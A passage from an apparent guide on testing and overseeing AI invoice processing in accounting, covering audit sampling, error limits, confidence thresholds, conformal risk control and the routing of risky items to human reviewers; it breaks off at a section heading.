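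When real errors are rare, a company can plant errors to test its checks. For example, if the AI misreads 1% of invoices, the company would have to go through about 5,000 invoices to find 50 misreadings for testing its extraction check. It can instead plant 50 errors, such as altered totals, and count how many the check stops. Companies can test human reviewers the same way. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the resulting catch rate is best treated as an upper estimate.

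Prompt writers should not see the test cases. They improve a prompt by running it on sample invoices and adding instructions to fix the mistakes, and after enough rounds it may suit those invoices better than invoices in general. KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024) recommends keeping training data and test data separate and restricting access to both. For the invoice company, that could mean tuning the prompt on 200 old invoices and locking away another 300 for the final test. If the team studies failures from that test to fix the prompt, the next test needs invoices the team hasn't seen.

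The company also has to define what counts as an error. *FinBalance* (2026) tested six models on turning bundles of source documents into journal entries that cite their evidence. In one part of the test, 52% of the entries with the correct account and amount cited the wrong documents. Prompts that stressed proper citation lowered that figure by only 1.4 percentage points. A company that counts only wrong figures as errors would miss these faulty citations, which matter if it needs to trace every entry to its source document.

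The error rate also depends on whether the company counts fields or whole invoices. Suppose the AI extracts five fields from each invoice and gets 98% of fields right. If the errors are independent, about 10% of invoices have at least one wrong field (1 − 0.98⁵). Some errors, such as a wrong supplier telephone number, do not affect the accounts. The company could therefore set separate limits for errors that change an amount or an account, errors that prevent an entry from being traced to its evidence, and harmless errors.

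A company should write down its limits for acceptable accuracy before it runs the test, because once a system has scored 94%, it is tempting to decide that 94% is enough. COSO expects companies to move from a single pass or fail to acceptable levels for accuracy, data leakage, bias and other qualities. Setting the limits early matters even more when there are several measures, since a system that does badly on one will usually do well on another.

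A test result applies only to the configuration that produced it, so the company should file it with a record of the prompt, model version, settings and plug-ins. It should also run each case several times, because the codes can vary between runs. Running 100 invoices three times measures consistency, but the sample is still 100 invoices, with no new suppliers or layouts.

### Certifying a tool for one use

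Audit firms have a similar problem when they build AI tools centrally and hand them to hundreds of audit teams. Many firms certify a tool before teams may use it, and under the FRC's guidance, each certification covers a tool for a particular use. By that logic, the invoice company could approve its system for supplier invoices but would need a separate approval to use it on leases, even with the same model. Defining the use broadly means fewer certifications, but each one takes more work.

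Certification can cover the tool's inputs, architecture and outputs. The FRC says that because the model is opaque, testing the outputs may matter more than it does for other software. Testing individual components can also show which ones are weak and where to put review points. A third party's assurance is useful, but a firm may still test the tool for its own use.

The FRC sets no pass mark. It leaves the tolerance for errors to professional judgement and says it depends on what happens to the output afterwards. The imaginary firm that summarises board minutes can certify an imperfect tool because its auditors must read the minutes anyway. The FRC says the tolerance would be lower if they didn't. In the contract example, the tool selects higher-risk contracts for audit testing, and nobody reviews each classification. Test results are then the main guide to how the tool will perform in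 use, and they are a good guide only if the test contracts resemble the real ones.

This kind of central testing is weaker when users write their own prompts, because testers cannot evaluate prompts that don't exist yet. Suppose the invoice company tests one prompt on 300 invoices and then lets each clerk ask the model in her own words where a bill should go. If the answers depend on the wording, the 300 results don't measure the accuracy of the clerks' prompts. The FRC's remedies are a library of tested prompts or more extensive review of the output. In the board minutes example, auditors use prewritten prompts and can consult a central technical team if they want to change one.

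Certification also expires, and the FRC's reasons for repeating it include an update that materially changes performance, a materially different use, observed problems, new standards and the passage of time. Before full certification, a firm may release a tool to a few teams, who often perform the full ordinary procedure alongside it. An invoice company that did the same would also collect known answers, since its clerks would code every invoice themselves.

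### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the company checks 25 random invoices from the live system and finds no errors. This is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random invoices are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the system gets 5% of invoices wrong, a sample of 25 will still contain no errors about 28% of the time (0.95²⁵).

The usual way to express this is a 95% upper limit, the highest error rate at which a clean sample would still turn up 5% of the time. It comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

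upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For larger samples this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small.

When the sample contains errors, the limit is the rate at which that many errors or fewer would turn up 5% of the time. For four errors in 300 invoices, p solves:

Σ (k = 0 to 4) C(300, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05

Here C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose k invoices out of 300. The answer is about 3%.

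| Invoices checked | Errors found | Error rate in the sample | 95% upper limit | Wrong invoices a month at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0% | 11.3% | 1,130 |
| 59 | 0 | 0% | just under 5% | 495 |
| 299 | 0 | 0% | just under 1% | 100 |
| 300 | 4 | 1.3% | about 3% | 300 |

If the invoice company's stage-by-stage checks leave 1.3% of invoices wrong, a sample of 300 should contain about four errors. On the same rough assumptions as before, a 1.3% error rate comes to about $1.6 million a year and the 3% limit to about $3.6 million. By the same method, the true rate could also be as low as about 0.5%, or roughly $550,000 a year. Materiality is $1.5 million, so this sample can't show whether the errors are material.

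The same arithmetic applies to catch rates. If a check stops 45 of 50 planted errors, its measured catch rate is 90%, but the true rate for errors of that kind could be as low as 80%.

These limits hold only for a random sample of the invoices the company wants to know about. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling for US listed companies, says that every item should have a chance of selection, and that a sample used to test a control should ideally come from the whole period under audit. A sample from March cannot show how a model update in June affected accuracy, which is one reason to repeat the sampling every month. The standard also warns that auditors cannot find omitted items by sampling recorded ones. The invoice company should therefore sample from the documents it received, because an invoice the AI lost is not in the ledger. If a document is missing and the auditor cannot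 check the item another way, the PCAOB ordinarily counts it as a deviation, a case where the control did not work as prescribed.

The limits also assume that the reviewer recognises every error. If she catches only 70% of errors and finds none in a sample of 299, the result supports an error rate under about 1.4% (1% ÷ 0.7), not 1%.

A third assumption is that the company tests only once. A system that is wrong 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting every invoice right in a random sample of 59. If a team tries 20 equally bad prompts, each on a fresh sample of 59, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The company should account for failed attempts when it evaluates a pass, or test the winning prompt again on new invoices.

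### Tolerable and expected error rates

When planning a sample, auditors set a tolerable rate, which is the highest rate of deviations they will accept without changing their planned assessment of the control. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who wants to rate control risk as low, and who has no other tests of the control, might set it at 5% or less. An auditor who has other evidence, or who plans to rely less on the control, might accept 10% or more. The PCAOB says that a sample of 60 with no deviations can support a tolerable rate of 5%, while two or more deviations may mean that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is too high. This matches the formula, which gives an upper limit of 4.9% with no deviations and about 10% with two.

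Using that 5% as an acceptable error rate for AI output would be a mistake. The PCAOB notes that deviations from controls usually lead to misstatements at a lower rate. For example, if a manager forgets to sign an approval, the payment may still be correct. But when the AI codes an invoice to the wrong account and no later check catches it, the ledger is wrong. On the invoice company's rough assumptions, 5% of invoices would be $6 million a year, four times materiality.

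The company can instead derive its tolerable error rate from materiality, which is $1.5 million, or 1.25% of its $120 million of invoices. The rate should be lower than 1.25%, because other processes will have errors too. If the company allows $1.2 million of errors in invoices, the tolerable rate is 1%, and it needs a sample of 299 invoices with no errors.

The expected rate is how often the auditor thinks deviations will occur, and it determines how many the sample must allow for. To support a claim that the error rate is under 1%, the company needs a sample of 299 invoices if it finds no errors, 473 if it finds one and 628 if it finds two. It should choose one of these plans in advance, because extending the sample after each error makes a system with too many errors more likely to pass.

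A good system can also fail a test on a small sample. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the tolerable rate, has only a 22% chance of processing all 299 sampled invoices correctly. If the company checks 1,950 invoices and allows up to 12 errors, the same system passes about 80% of the time. The PCAOB treats a wrong failure as a problem of efficiency, since it leads to extra work, and a wrong pass as a problem of effectiveness. For a company deciding whether to use AI at all, the extra work may make the project uneconomic.

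Neither judgemental sampling nor a lower confidence level is a strong argument against samples this large. The PCAOB allows non-statistical sampling, in which auditors choose the sample size by judgement, but says that a properly chosen judgemental sample will ordinarily be as large as an efficient statistical one, or larger. It also mentions a risk of 5% to 10% for tests of controls, but even at 10%, which corresponds to 90% confidence, a clean sample of 25 leaves an upper limit of 8.8% on the error rate. A small company usually needs about as large a sample as a big one, because the size of the population has almost no effect unless it is very small.

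### Counting money as well as errors

Two samples with the same number of errors can project to very different dollar amounts. The PCAOB's method scales the errors in a sample up to the population. For example, if an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000, the projection is $60,000. Suppose the invoice company finds four errors in 300 invoices, a rate of 1.3%, in each of two months. The first month's errors total $400, which projects to about $13,000 across all 10,000 invoices. The second month's errors total $8,000, which projects to about $267,000.

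A simple random sample is poor at finding the most expensive errors. Suppose 100 of the company's monthly invoices are above $20,000 and together account for $4 million of the $10 million total. A sample of 300 will contain about three of these large invoices. Even if the sample contains no errors, nearly 100 invoices could be wrong, and in the worst case almost all of those would be large ones.

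The company can deal with this while still checking only 300 invoices by stratifying, which means dividing the invoices into groups and testing each group separately. It can check all 100 large invoices and a random 200 of the other 9,900. If it corrects any errors it finds in the large invoices and finds none in the 200, the upper limit for the smaller invoices is 1.5%. That is about 147 invoices, worth roughly $89,000 a month or $1.07 million a year if they are of average size for their group, which is within the company's $1.2 million allowance. The PCAOB likewise has auditors individually examine any items too important to leave to sampling, and lets them group the rest by value or other characteristics.

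Document type matters as much as value. COSO suggests measuring the accuracy of each field by type of template, and the legal team's trouble with scanned faxes shows why. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 invoices are scans, and three of the four errors in the sample are among its 30 scans. The error rate is then 10% for scans and 0.4% for everything else, so the average of 1.3% is far from both. Because the sample has only 30 scans, the upper limit on their error rate is about 24%.

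To learn more, the company could check 150 scans and 150 other invoices, then weight the results by each group's share of the mail. If it finds 15 errors among the scans and one among the others, the raw error rate is 5.3%, but scans are only a tenth of the mail, so the rate for the whole process is about 1.6%. Drawing separate conclusions about each group takes many more invoices. To support an error rate under 1% for each of ten templates, the company would need 2,990 error-free invoices in total. A company will probably do this only for groups of invoices that involve a lot of money or have a bad record.

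The cause of an error can matter more than the number of errors. The PCAOB asks auditors to consider whether deviations come from carelessness, misunderstood instructions or something deliberate. An AI might misread a total because of a smudge on a single page, or because the supplier has redesigned its invoice template. If the template has changed, the company should check all of that supplier's invoices, whatever the overall error rate.

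### What published tests show

Published results on finance tasks range from nearly perfect to barely half right, largely because the tasks differ. Extracting fields from a standard form is at the easy end. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) at the insurer John Hancock tested eleven systems on 750 artificial bank cheques. They scored the systems with F1, which combines the share of extracted values that are correct with the share of true values that the system found. A perfect score is 1. The best openly available models scored above 0.98 after additional training on 3,000 examples, higher than any commercial model without such training. GPT-5 did best among the commercial models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed badly on a single field, the date, which a company could easily miss if it looked only at average scores.

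Tasks closer to an accountant's whole job are much harder for AI models. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 160 tasks in ten simulated companies, such as reconciling accounts, accruing expenses and posting transactions. Experts solved each task and wrote the grading criteria. Claude Fable 5 came first with 56.4%, followed by Muse Spark 1.1 with 52.6%. These scores measure performance against the criteria, not the share of transactions that were correct, and newer models may do better. Scores also rose as the researchers increased the computation budget from $1 to $50, so a test run on a larger budget than the live system's can overstate the live system's accuracy.

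Most of these tests use generated documents. In *FinBalance*, people wrote the accounting scenarios and a program composed the documents from them. This gives every case a definite answer, but the documents may lack problems found in real ones, such as coffee stains, missing pages and changes in a supplier's layout. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) is closer to practice because it takes its answers from a real organisation's ledger. It tests whether a model can produce the exact entry the organisation used, so a model could lose marks for a defensible alternative or gain them for repeating the organisation's mistake.

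A public benchmark can help a company choose which models to try and suggest cases for its own test set. After reading Patel and colleagues, for instance, the invoice company might add some unusual date formats. But a public benchmark can't supply the error rate for a particular company's invoices, because it doesn't contain that company's suppliers, chart of accounts or capitalisation rules, and its mix of easy and hard documents will be different. It also tests a model with the researchers' prompt and settings. If its questions and answers are public, a model may have been trained on them.

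## Sending risky items to a person

The invoice company's stage-by-stage checks leave about 130 wrong invoices among the 10,000 it processes each month, and nobody knows which ones they are. A clerk could review every invoice before the system posts it. If each review takes nine minutes and costs $6, this would cost $60,000 a month. If the clerk catches 70% of the errors, 39 wrong invoices would remain. That rate is optimistic, since He and colleagues measured 44–61% for people checking financial documents. The company would rather have people review the invoices where they are most likely to prevent a loss and let the system post the others.

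### Four reasons to review an item

A system can send an item to a person because the model's confidence is low, a mistake would have serious consequences, a written rule requires it, or the item was picked at random.

| Trigger | Example | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The model's score for an account code is below 95% | Errors the model is sure about |
| High stakes | The invoice is above $20,000 | Small errors that add up |
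| Rule | The supplier is new, or the invoice breaks a purchasing policy | Problems that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Random selection | The system draws 300 of the invoices it would otherwise post unreviewed | Most individual errors |

Rules are useful where scores are least reliable. For example, a new supplier's invoice may be legible and get a high score, even though the company has no history to show which account it belongs in. A rule can send all such invoices to a clerk, regardless of their scores.

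Random selection catches few errors. If 0.5% of the automatically posted invoices are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain one or two errors. Random selection is used to measure the overall error rate, which the other triggers can't do because they pick out unusual invoices. Over a year, the company would check 3,600 random invoices. If 18 of them were wrong, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be about 0.74%, provided the rate had stayed the same all year.

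The triggers work best together. In one of COSO's examples, an AI agent that reconciles accounts posts an entry only if its confidence is above a validated threshold and no policy exception applies. Everything else goes to a queue with enough context for a person to decide. For a system that extracts invoice data, Emett and colleagues suggest every trigger except invoice size: confidence thresholds, human review of new templates and monthly accuracy sampling.

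*AI for ICFR*, a guide from the accounting firm Crowe (Elggren, Qiu and Norton, 2026), sorts AI uses into three tiers, mainly by how much is at stake. In the top tier, which includes manual journal entries and fair value estimates, a person approves every output before anyone uses it. In the middle tier, which includes reconciliations and accruals for unpaid bills, people monitor the process and step in when an exception occurs. In the bottom tier, which includes data extraction and matching, the AI works within set rules and people periodically review the exceptions.

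This is a sensible way to decide how much attention a process needs, but it is too coarse for routing individual items. A $40 invoice and a $400,000 invoice go through the same extraction step and would land in the same low tier, so the company still needs a way to tell them apart.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an item is wrong, L the loss if the error goes through, d the reviewer's catch rate and c the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With a review, the company pays c and still bears the loss from errors the reviewer misses, which is p × (1 − d) × L. Review is therefore cheaper when:

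c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L

This simplifies to:

p × L × d > c

Low confidence matters because it suggests a high p, and high stakes because they mean a high L. The catch rate, d, matters just as much. If a reviewer sees only the ledger line and not the invoice, her d may be close to zero, and sending her even the riskiest items wastes money.

Suppose the invoice company ranks its invoices by confidence and posts the top 7,000 automatically. If 0.5% of those are wrong, they contain 35 errors. The other 3,000 contain the remaining 95, an error rate of about 3.2%. Clerks who review all 3,000 and catch 70% of the errors will miss about 29. About 64 wrong invoices then reach the ledger, half as many as before. Reviewing 3,000 randomly chosen invoices instead would leave about 103.

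So far this ignores the size of the invoices. Suppose an error costs the company 10% of the invoice on average, because it recovers most overpayments and corrects most wrong codes eventually. For an invoice worth V, a review pays when:

- **Among the 7,000 confident invoices:** 0.005 × 0.10 × V × 0.7 > $6, so V must be above about $17,100.
- **Among the other 3,000:** 0.0317 × 0.10 × V × 0.7 > $6, so V must be above about $2,700.

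By this rule, most of the 3,000 reviews are not worth their cost. Reviewing an average $1,000 invoice in the less confident group costs $6 and prevents about $2.20 of expected loss. All 3,000 reviews cost $18,000 a month and save about $6,700.

But the financial statements can be wrong by much more than the company loses. A $1,000 repair bill recorded in the equipment account misstates that account by $1,000, even if it takes only a few minutes to correct. On the same rough assumptions, the 3,000 reviews cut the annual misstatement from $1.56 million to about $760,000, well below the materiality threshold of $1.5 million. The company should therefore apply the cost rule first and then add reviews until the expected misstatement is within its $1.2 million allowance.

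The reviews that remove the most misstatement per dollar spent should come first. The 100 invoices above $20,000 account for $4 million of the $10 million monthly total. If they have the same 1.3% error rate as the rest, reviewing them removes about $36,000 of expected misstatement a month for $600. Reviewing the 3,000 least confident invoices removes about $67,000 but costs 30 times as much.

The rule also assumes that reviewers never introduce errors. Suppose a clerk wrongly changes one correct invoice in 500, and each such mistake costs the same as one of the AI's. For high-confidence invoices, these mistakes cancel more than half of the benefit of review, and the invoice value above which a review pays for itself rises from $17,100 to about $40,000.

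### The reject option and selective classification

Researchers call this routing a reject option, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1970 in work on pattern recognition. If a wrong answer costs L and declining to answer costs c, a system should decline whenever its chance of error is above c/L. If the probabilities are right, no other rule makes fewer errors while declining equally often. Chow's rule is the cost rule with a perfect reviewer, and with an imperfect one the cutoff becomes c/(L × d).

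At the invoice company, the system should send a $1,000 invoice to a clerk when its confidence is below about 91%, and a $10,000 invoice when it is below about 99.1%. For invoices under about $86, a review costs more than it can save, even if the AI is certain to be wrong. A single confidence threshold for all invoices is therefore too strict for small ones, too loose for large ones, or both.

Often a company has no good estimate of L and starts from a target error rate instead. This is selective classification. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, defines the goal as finding a threshold θ that satisfies:

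P(wrong | confidence > θ) ≤ α

Here α is the highest acceptable error rate among the items the system handles alone. Coverage is the share of items it handles alone. Raising the threshold usually lowers both the actual error rate among those items and the coverage. The table illustrates this by adding some invented points to the invoice example.

| Posted automatically | Wrong among those | Sent to review | Wrong in total after review | Review cost per extra error caught |
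|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 130 (1.3%) | 0 | 130 | |
| 9,000 | 72 (0.8%) | 1,000 | 89 | $150 |
| 7,000 | 35 (0.5%) | 3,000 | 64 | $460 |
| 5,000 | 15 (0.3%) | 5,000 | 50 | $860 |
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 39 | $2,900 |

The first 1,000 reviews would reduce the expected misstatement the most, bringing it down to about $1.07 million a year. That is within the allowance but leaves little room for a bad month. After that, each error takes more reviews to catch because the remaining invoices are mostly correct.

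*Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) lists three measures of such a process: the straight-through processing rate, the manual review rate and the false auto-approval rate. With 7,000 invoices posted automatically, the first two are 70% and 30%. The third depends on the denominator, since the 35 errors are 0.5% of the invoices posted automatically, 0.35% of all invoices, and 27% of all wrong invoices. A company that reports this rate to its auditor should say which denominator it used.

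### A guarantee for the threshold

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to calculate the company's threshold with a mathematical guarantee. If the company instead tried several thresholds on old invoices and kept the one that looked best, that threshold's good result would be partly due to luck.

The method needs n calibration items with known answers, which for the company are invoices that people have already checked. For each threshold λ, it calculates R(λ), the average loss on those items. If B is the largest possible loss on one item and α is the target, the method chooses the lowest λ that satisfies:

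(n × R(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next item is at most α:

E[loss on item n + 1] ≤ α

Suppose the loss is 1 if the system posts a wrong invoice automatically and 0 otherwise, so B is 1. The company has 1,000 checked invoices and a target of 0.5%. If k of the 1,000 are both wrong and above the threshold, the condition is (k + 1)/1,001 ≤ 0.005, so k can be at most 4. The company sets the threshold as low as it can without exceeding four such errors. On average, the system will then post at most 50 wrong invoices a month without review. With fewer than 199 calibration invoices, the condition fails even if k is 0, and the method sends every invoice to a person.

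The guarantee depends on several conditions, but not on the quality of the confidence scores. If the scores are poor, the threshold will be very high and few invoices will pass it.

The calibration invoices and the next invoice must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This assumption fails when a supplier redesigns its template or the company acquires a business with different suppliers. It also fails if the calibration invoices come from the review queue, because those are harder than typical invoices. According to *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026), the theory also treats the model as fixed, so an old threshold loses its guarantee when a vendor updates the model. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to non-exchangeable data, but for most companies it is probably simpler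 to recalibrate after each known change and review everything affected until recalibration is done.

The loss must also never rise as the threshold rises. The share of all invoices that the system posts wrongly meets this condition, but the error rate among posted invoices, which selective classification tries to control, does not. For example, suppose 100 invoices score above 90% and one of them is wrong. If that invoice is also among the 20 that score above 99%, raising the threshold from 90% to 99% increases the error rate from 1% to 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the basic method can miss its target by almost any amount when this condition fails.

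Angelopoulos (2026) gives a version for selective classification, in which the accuracy of accepted items is at least:

1 − α − 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

K is the number of ranked items the threshold moves past when one item drops out of the data. It tends to be small if the scores rank items well. If K averages 2 for the company's 1,000 invoices, a 0.5% target becomes a guarantee of about 0.9%, so the correction is nearly as large as the target.

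The basic guarantee is an average over both the new item and the random choice of calibration data, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Some calibration samples will produce a threshold that is too low, and the company can't tell whether it has one of them. For a threshold fixed in advance, four errors in 1,000 would give a 95% upper limit on the error rate of about 0.9%, not 0.5%. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to each supplier or type of document.

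A related method called Learn-Then-Test tests possible thresholds statistically and accepts one only if the error rate is below the target at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%. This is closer to what auditors are used to. The method can also directly control the error rate among accepted items. However, its threshold is stricter, so more items need review.

### Do confidence scores match accuracy?

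There are three main ways to get a confidence score from a language model. The model can state a number, such as "95% sure". Software can read the probabilities the model assigned to the words or digits (tokens) of its answer. Or the company can run the model several times and count how often the answers agree.

A score can be judged on its calibration and on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Scores are calibrated if they match actual accuracy, so that 90% of the answers scored at 90% are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by score and averages the gap between score and accuracy across the groups. AUROC measures separation as the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If a system with an error rate of 1.3% gave every invoice a score of 98.7%, its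 scores would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which invoices to review.

Two studies from 2026 measured these scores on DocILE, a public collection of real invoices. Kumar's *Beyond Logprobs* tested GPT-4o. *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, by Jin, Wang and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC, tested Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Type of score | AUROC, Kumar | Calibration error, Kumar | AUROC, Jin and colleagues |
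|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.69 | 16 points | 0.70–0.74 |
| Token probability | 0.71 | 25 points | not tested |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.74 | 8 points | 0.66–0.73 |

All three measures distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones only slightly better than chance. Agreement between samples had the smallest calibration error in Kumar's test, but it required five runs instead of one. In the other study, it did no better than stated confidence. Jin and colleagues explain that sampling finds only errors that vary from run to run. If the model reads the same wrong date every time, all five samples agree and the check misses the error.

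Kumar's figures call for some caution. The test set had only 267 fields, and the author works for a software company that processes financial documents. The paper's headline accuracy for its own system, which covers 80% of the extracted fields, is also higher than its data allow. About 73% of all the extracted fields were right, so no selection of 80% of them could be more than about 92% right.

The bank's study also measured how much work the scores would save. With a target of at most 10% errors among approved fields, the system could approve no more than 7% of fields on any of three datasets using either stated confidence or agreement. The researchers then built a score that combines the legibility of the text, the position of a value on the page compared with similar documents, format and arithmetic checks, and agreement with the second model. This raised AUROC to between 0.91 and 0.997,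 and the system could approve 49–72% of fields at the same target.

That is a large improvement, but a 10% error rate is far too high for the invoice company. Lowering the target to 5% cut coverage on the real invoices from 49% to 28%, and the study doesn't report results for a target near 1%. The test was also unusually hard, since both models got only just over half of the fields on those invoices right. A company with cleaner documents and a stronger model should be able to post more.

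Tests outside accounting had similar results. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3–9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini answered 50 difficult science questions. The correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for a token-based score. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance, but none of the scores was reliable enough to use alone.

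Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are not reliably calibrated either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averaged the confidence that models stated across samples with the same answer, and found a calibration error of about 18 points on familiar types of question and 31 on unfamiliar ones. Additional training reduced these errors to 10 and 18. This suggests that the invoice company's confidence scores will be least accurate for new suppliers and layouts, which is another reason to route those by rule.

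No type of score is clearly the best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons reached opposite conclusions, and shows that the ranking of scores can change with the method of measurement even when the answers are the same. The company should compare the scores on its own invoices. It should also check separation before calibration, because poor calibration is easier to fix. Kumar cut the calibration error of a combined score from 20 points to 3 by adjusting it against known answers, but its AUROC stayed at 0.93.

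### Confident errors and omissions

In one of the bank's cases, Gemini had to find the issue date on a broadcaster's order confirmation. It returned the date the page was printed, with a stated confidence of 99.5%. The date was easy to read, so a legibility check would have passed it. But it was in the page footer, where issue dates rarely appear, so the combined score was only 8%.

Catching confident errors therefore requires evidence that doesn't depend on the model's confidence score, such as the position on the page, the purchase order or a second model's reading. But the layout check is least reliable on new templates, and two models can make the same error. The company still needs to send invoices above the value limit to a person, even when every score is high, and to check a random sample to estimate how many confident errors get through.

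Omissions are harder to send to a reviewer because only outputs get scores. If the AI overlooks a $400 fuel surcharge on page two, the record has no surcharge and no low score to trigger a review. The company can give the AI a list of items to look for and make it answer "found" or "not found" for each. A rule can then send unexpected "not found" answers to a clerk, such as one for a fuel charge from a supplier that usually adds it.

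Kumar's system reads each document twice, using different prompts. One prompt names each field to extract, and the model tends to produce a value even when the document has none. With the other, the model lists what it finds and tends to miss inconspicuous items. If only one reading contains a surcharge, a person should check the document. In Kumar's test, the second reading raised AUROC only from 0.911 to 0.928, but the test didn't measure omissions separately.

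*CARE* (2026), a safety layer for AI summaries of medical documents, sets separate statistical limits on invented content and omissions. A company could do the same for contract summaries, but it would first need contracts in which people had marked everything a summary should include.

None of this helps when a whole document is missing or a bill hasn't arrived, so the trigger for human review then has to come from outside the documents. After COSO's accounting team missed a supplier's monthly cost, it set limits on the difference between expected and recorded expenses, and anything beyond those limits now goes straight to a person.

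### Invoices that stay under the limit

A limit on value gives people a reason to stay below it. If clerks review confident invoices only above $17,100, a supplier who wants to avoid scrutiny can bill a $45,000 job as three invoices of $15,000. The cost rule would pass each one, since reviewing it would prevent only about $5.25 of expected loss. But that figure assumes the 0.5% error rate of ordinary confident invoices, and a deliberately split invoice is much more likely to have something wrong with it.

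The company can apply the limit to totals as well as single invoices. For example, the system could add up everything a supplier bills against the same purchase order within 30 days and send the group to a clerk once the total passes $17,100. Grouping by supplier alone would raise many false alarms, because an office supplier may legitimately send dozens of small bills a month. But a supplier could spread a job over several purchase orders, so it also makes sense to look for several invoices just under the limit. Random selection also helps, because nobody can arrange an invoice to avoid it.

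An invoice can also fall under the limit by accident. If the AI misreads $48,000 as $4,800, the system will check the wrong amount against the limit and may post the invoice. It is safer to check the largest amount available from the extraction, the purchase order and the second model. A large invoice then reaches a clerk unless every source has the amount too low.

### Queues larger than reviewers can handle

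At nine minutes each, 3,000 reviews take 450 hours a month, or about three full-time clerks. Suppose several suppliers change their templates and the system starts sending 4,000 invoices a month to review. If the clerks keep their pace, 3,000 invoices will be waiting after three months. If they review all 4,000 each month instead, they have less than seven minutes for each invoice. If the catch rate then fell from 70% to 50%, the number of wrong invoices reaching the ledger would rise from 64 to about 83, even if the additional 1,000 invoices contained no errors.

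The clerks should review invoices in descending order of p × L × d, so that the reviews that prevent the most loss come first. The oldest invoice may not be the most urgent, though the company also has to consider payment deadlines. Unreviewed invoices should stay in the queue, because if the system posts them automatically after a few days, a backlog silently loosens the review threshold. At month-end, the company can record an estimate of the costs still waiting for review, so that the accounts don't leave them out.

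Finding out why the queue is growing also helps. Elggren and colleagues warn that a sudden rise in exceptions can point to a control breakdown, a configuration problem or a change in the data. If 500 of the waiting invoices share a new template, a clerk can review a few, have someone correct the extraction, and rerun the rest, which is much faster than making the same correction 500 times.

The company may be tempted instead to lower the confidence threshold until the queue is manageable. Emett and colleagues list "threshold creep" among the risks of automated posting and want several people to approve any change to the threshold. They also recommend tracking queue size and how long items take to clear, and suggest service-level agreements for exception queues. If the company can handle only 1,000 reviews a month, it may still decide to post 9,000 invoices automatically, but it should decide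 in advance, knowing that about 89 wrong invoices will reach the ledger each month instead of 64.

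## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

The routing calculations for the invoice company assumed that clerks catch 70% of the wrong invoices they review. The system posts 35 wrong invoices a month without review, and the review queue contains another 95. To stay within its $1.2 million allowance, the company can let about 100 wrong invoices a month into the ledger, so its clerks have to catch at least 32% of the errors in the queue. However, in some experiments experienced professionals did worse when an AI had already given them the wrong answer.

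### What a review has to include

Accountants often mean different things by a "human in the loop". In Accounting Today's *AI in accounting*, several firms use the term to describe accountability more than a review procedure. RSM traces every AI output to a professional who is responsible for it, and a KPMG managing director says that everyone in the firm is a human in the loop. OJ Laos, who directs the AI lab at the accounting firm Armanino, compares the phrase to calling a product "all natural". Accountability helps when something goes wrong, but a name on a record doesn't show that anyone checked it.

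If a clerk at the invoice company sees only "building repairs, $1,000, confidence 96%" and clicks "approve", she has signed off on the invoice without reviewing it. To review it, she has to see the original document, the purchase order and the record of goods received as well as the fields the AI extracted. She then checks each important field against a definite source, such as the amount against the invoice and the account against the company's rule on equipment, and decides whether to approve, correct, reject or escalate the invoice. She records what she compared and changed, and the software keeps the AI's original answer so that the company can count corrections later.

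The FRC wants a reviewer to ask whether the output suits its intended use, whether it is complete, accurate and consistent, and whether it fits what she knows about the business. It suggests she may need to form her own view first. For example, an auditor reviewing an AI's list of risks could draw up her own and compare the two.

The reviewer must also be able to recognise an error. Any clerk can spot a misread total, but a reviewer needs to know the capitalisation rules to see that the cost of a new machine shouldn't be recorded as repairs. RSM sends tax position papers drafted by AI to tax experts as well as to the user's supervisors. The FRC also recommends telling reviewers which errors appeared in testing, so they know where to look.

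The reviewer should be independent of whoever configured the system. An employee who wrote the instruction "code all bills from repair shops as repairs" will probably agree with the code that results, and may also want the project to succeed.

Giving reviewers enough time and authority is harder than it seems, because approving an invoice usually takes less effort than rejecting it. Enrico Palmerino, chief executive of the accounting software company Botkeeper, told Accounting Today that correcting an AI might take him 5 to 15 minutes, so he would usually let the mistake go. A clerk who must clear a fixed number of invoices a day has the same incentive. The company can reduce that incentive by counting a rejected invoice as finished work and giving the correction to someone else. It should also require a written reason from any manager who overrules a rejection.

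### Invented references in a government report

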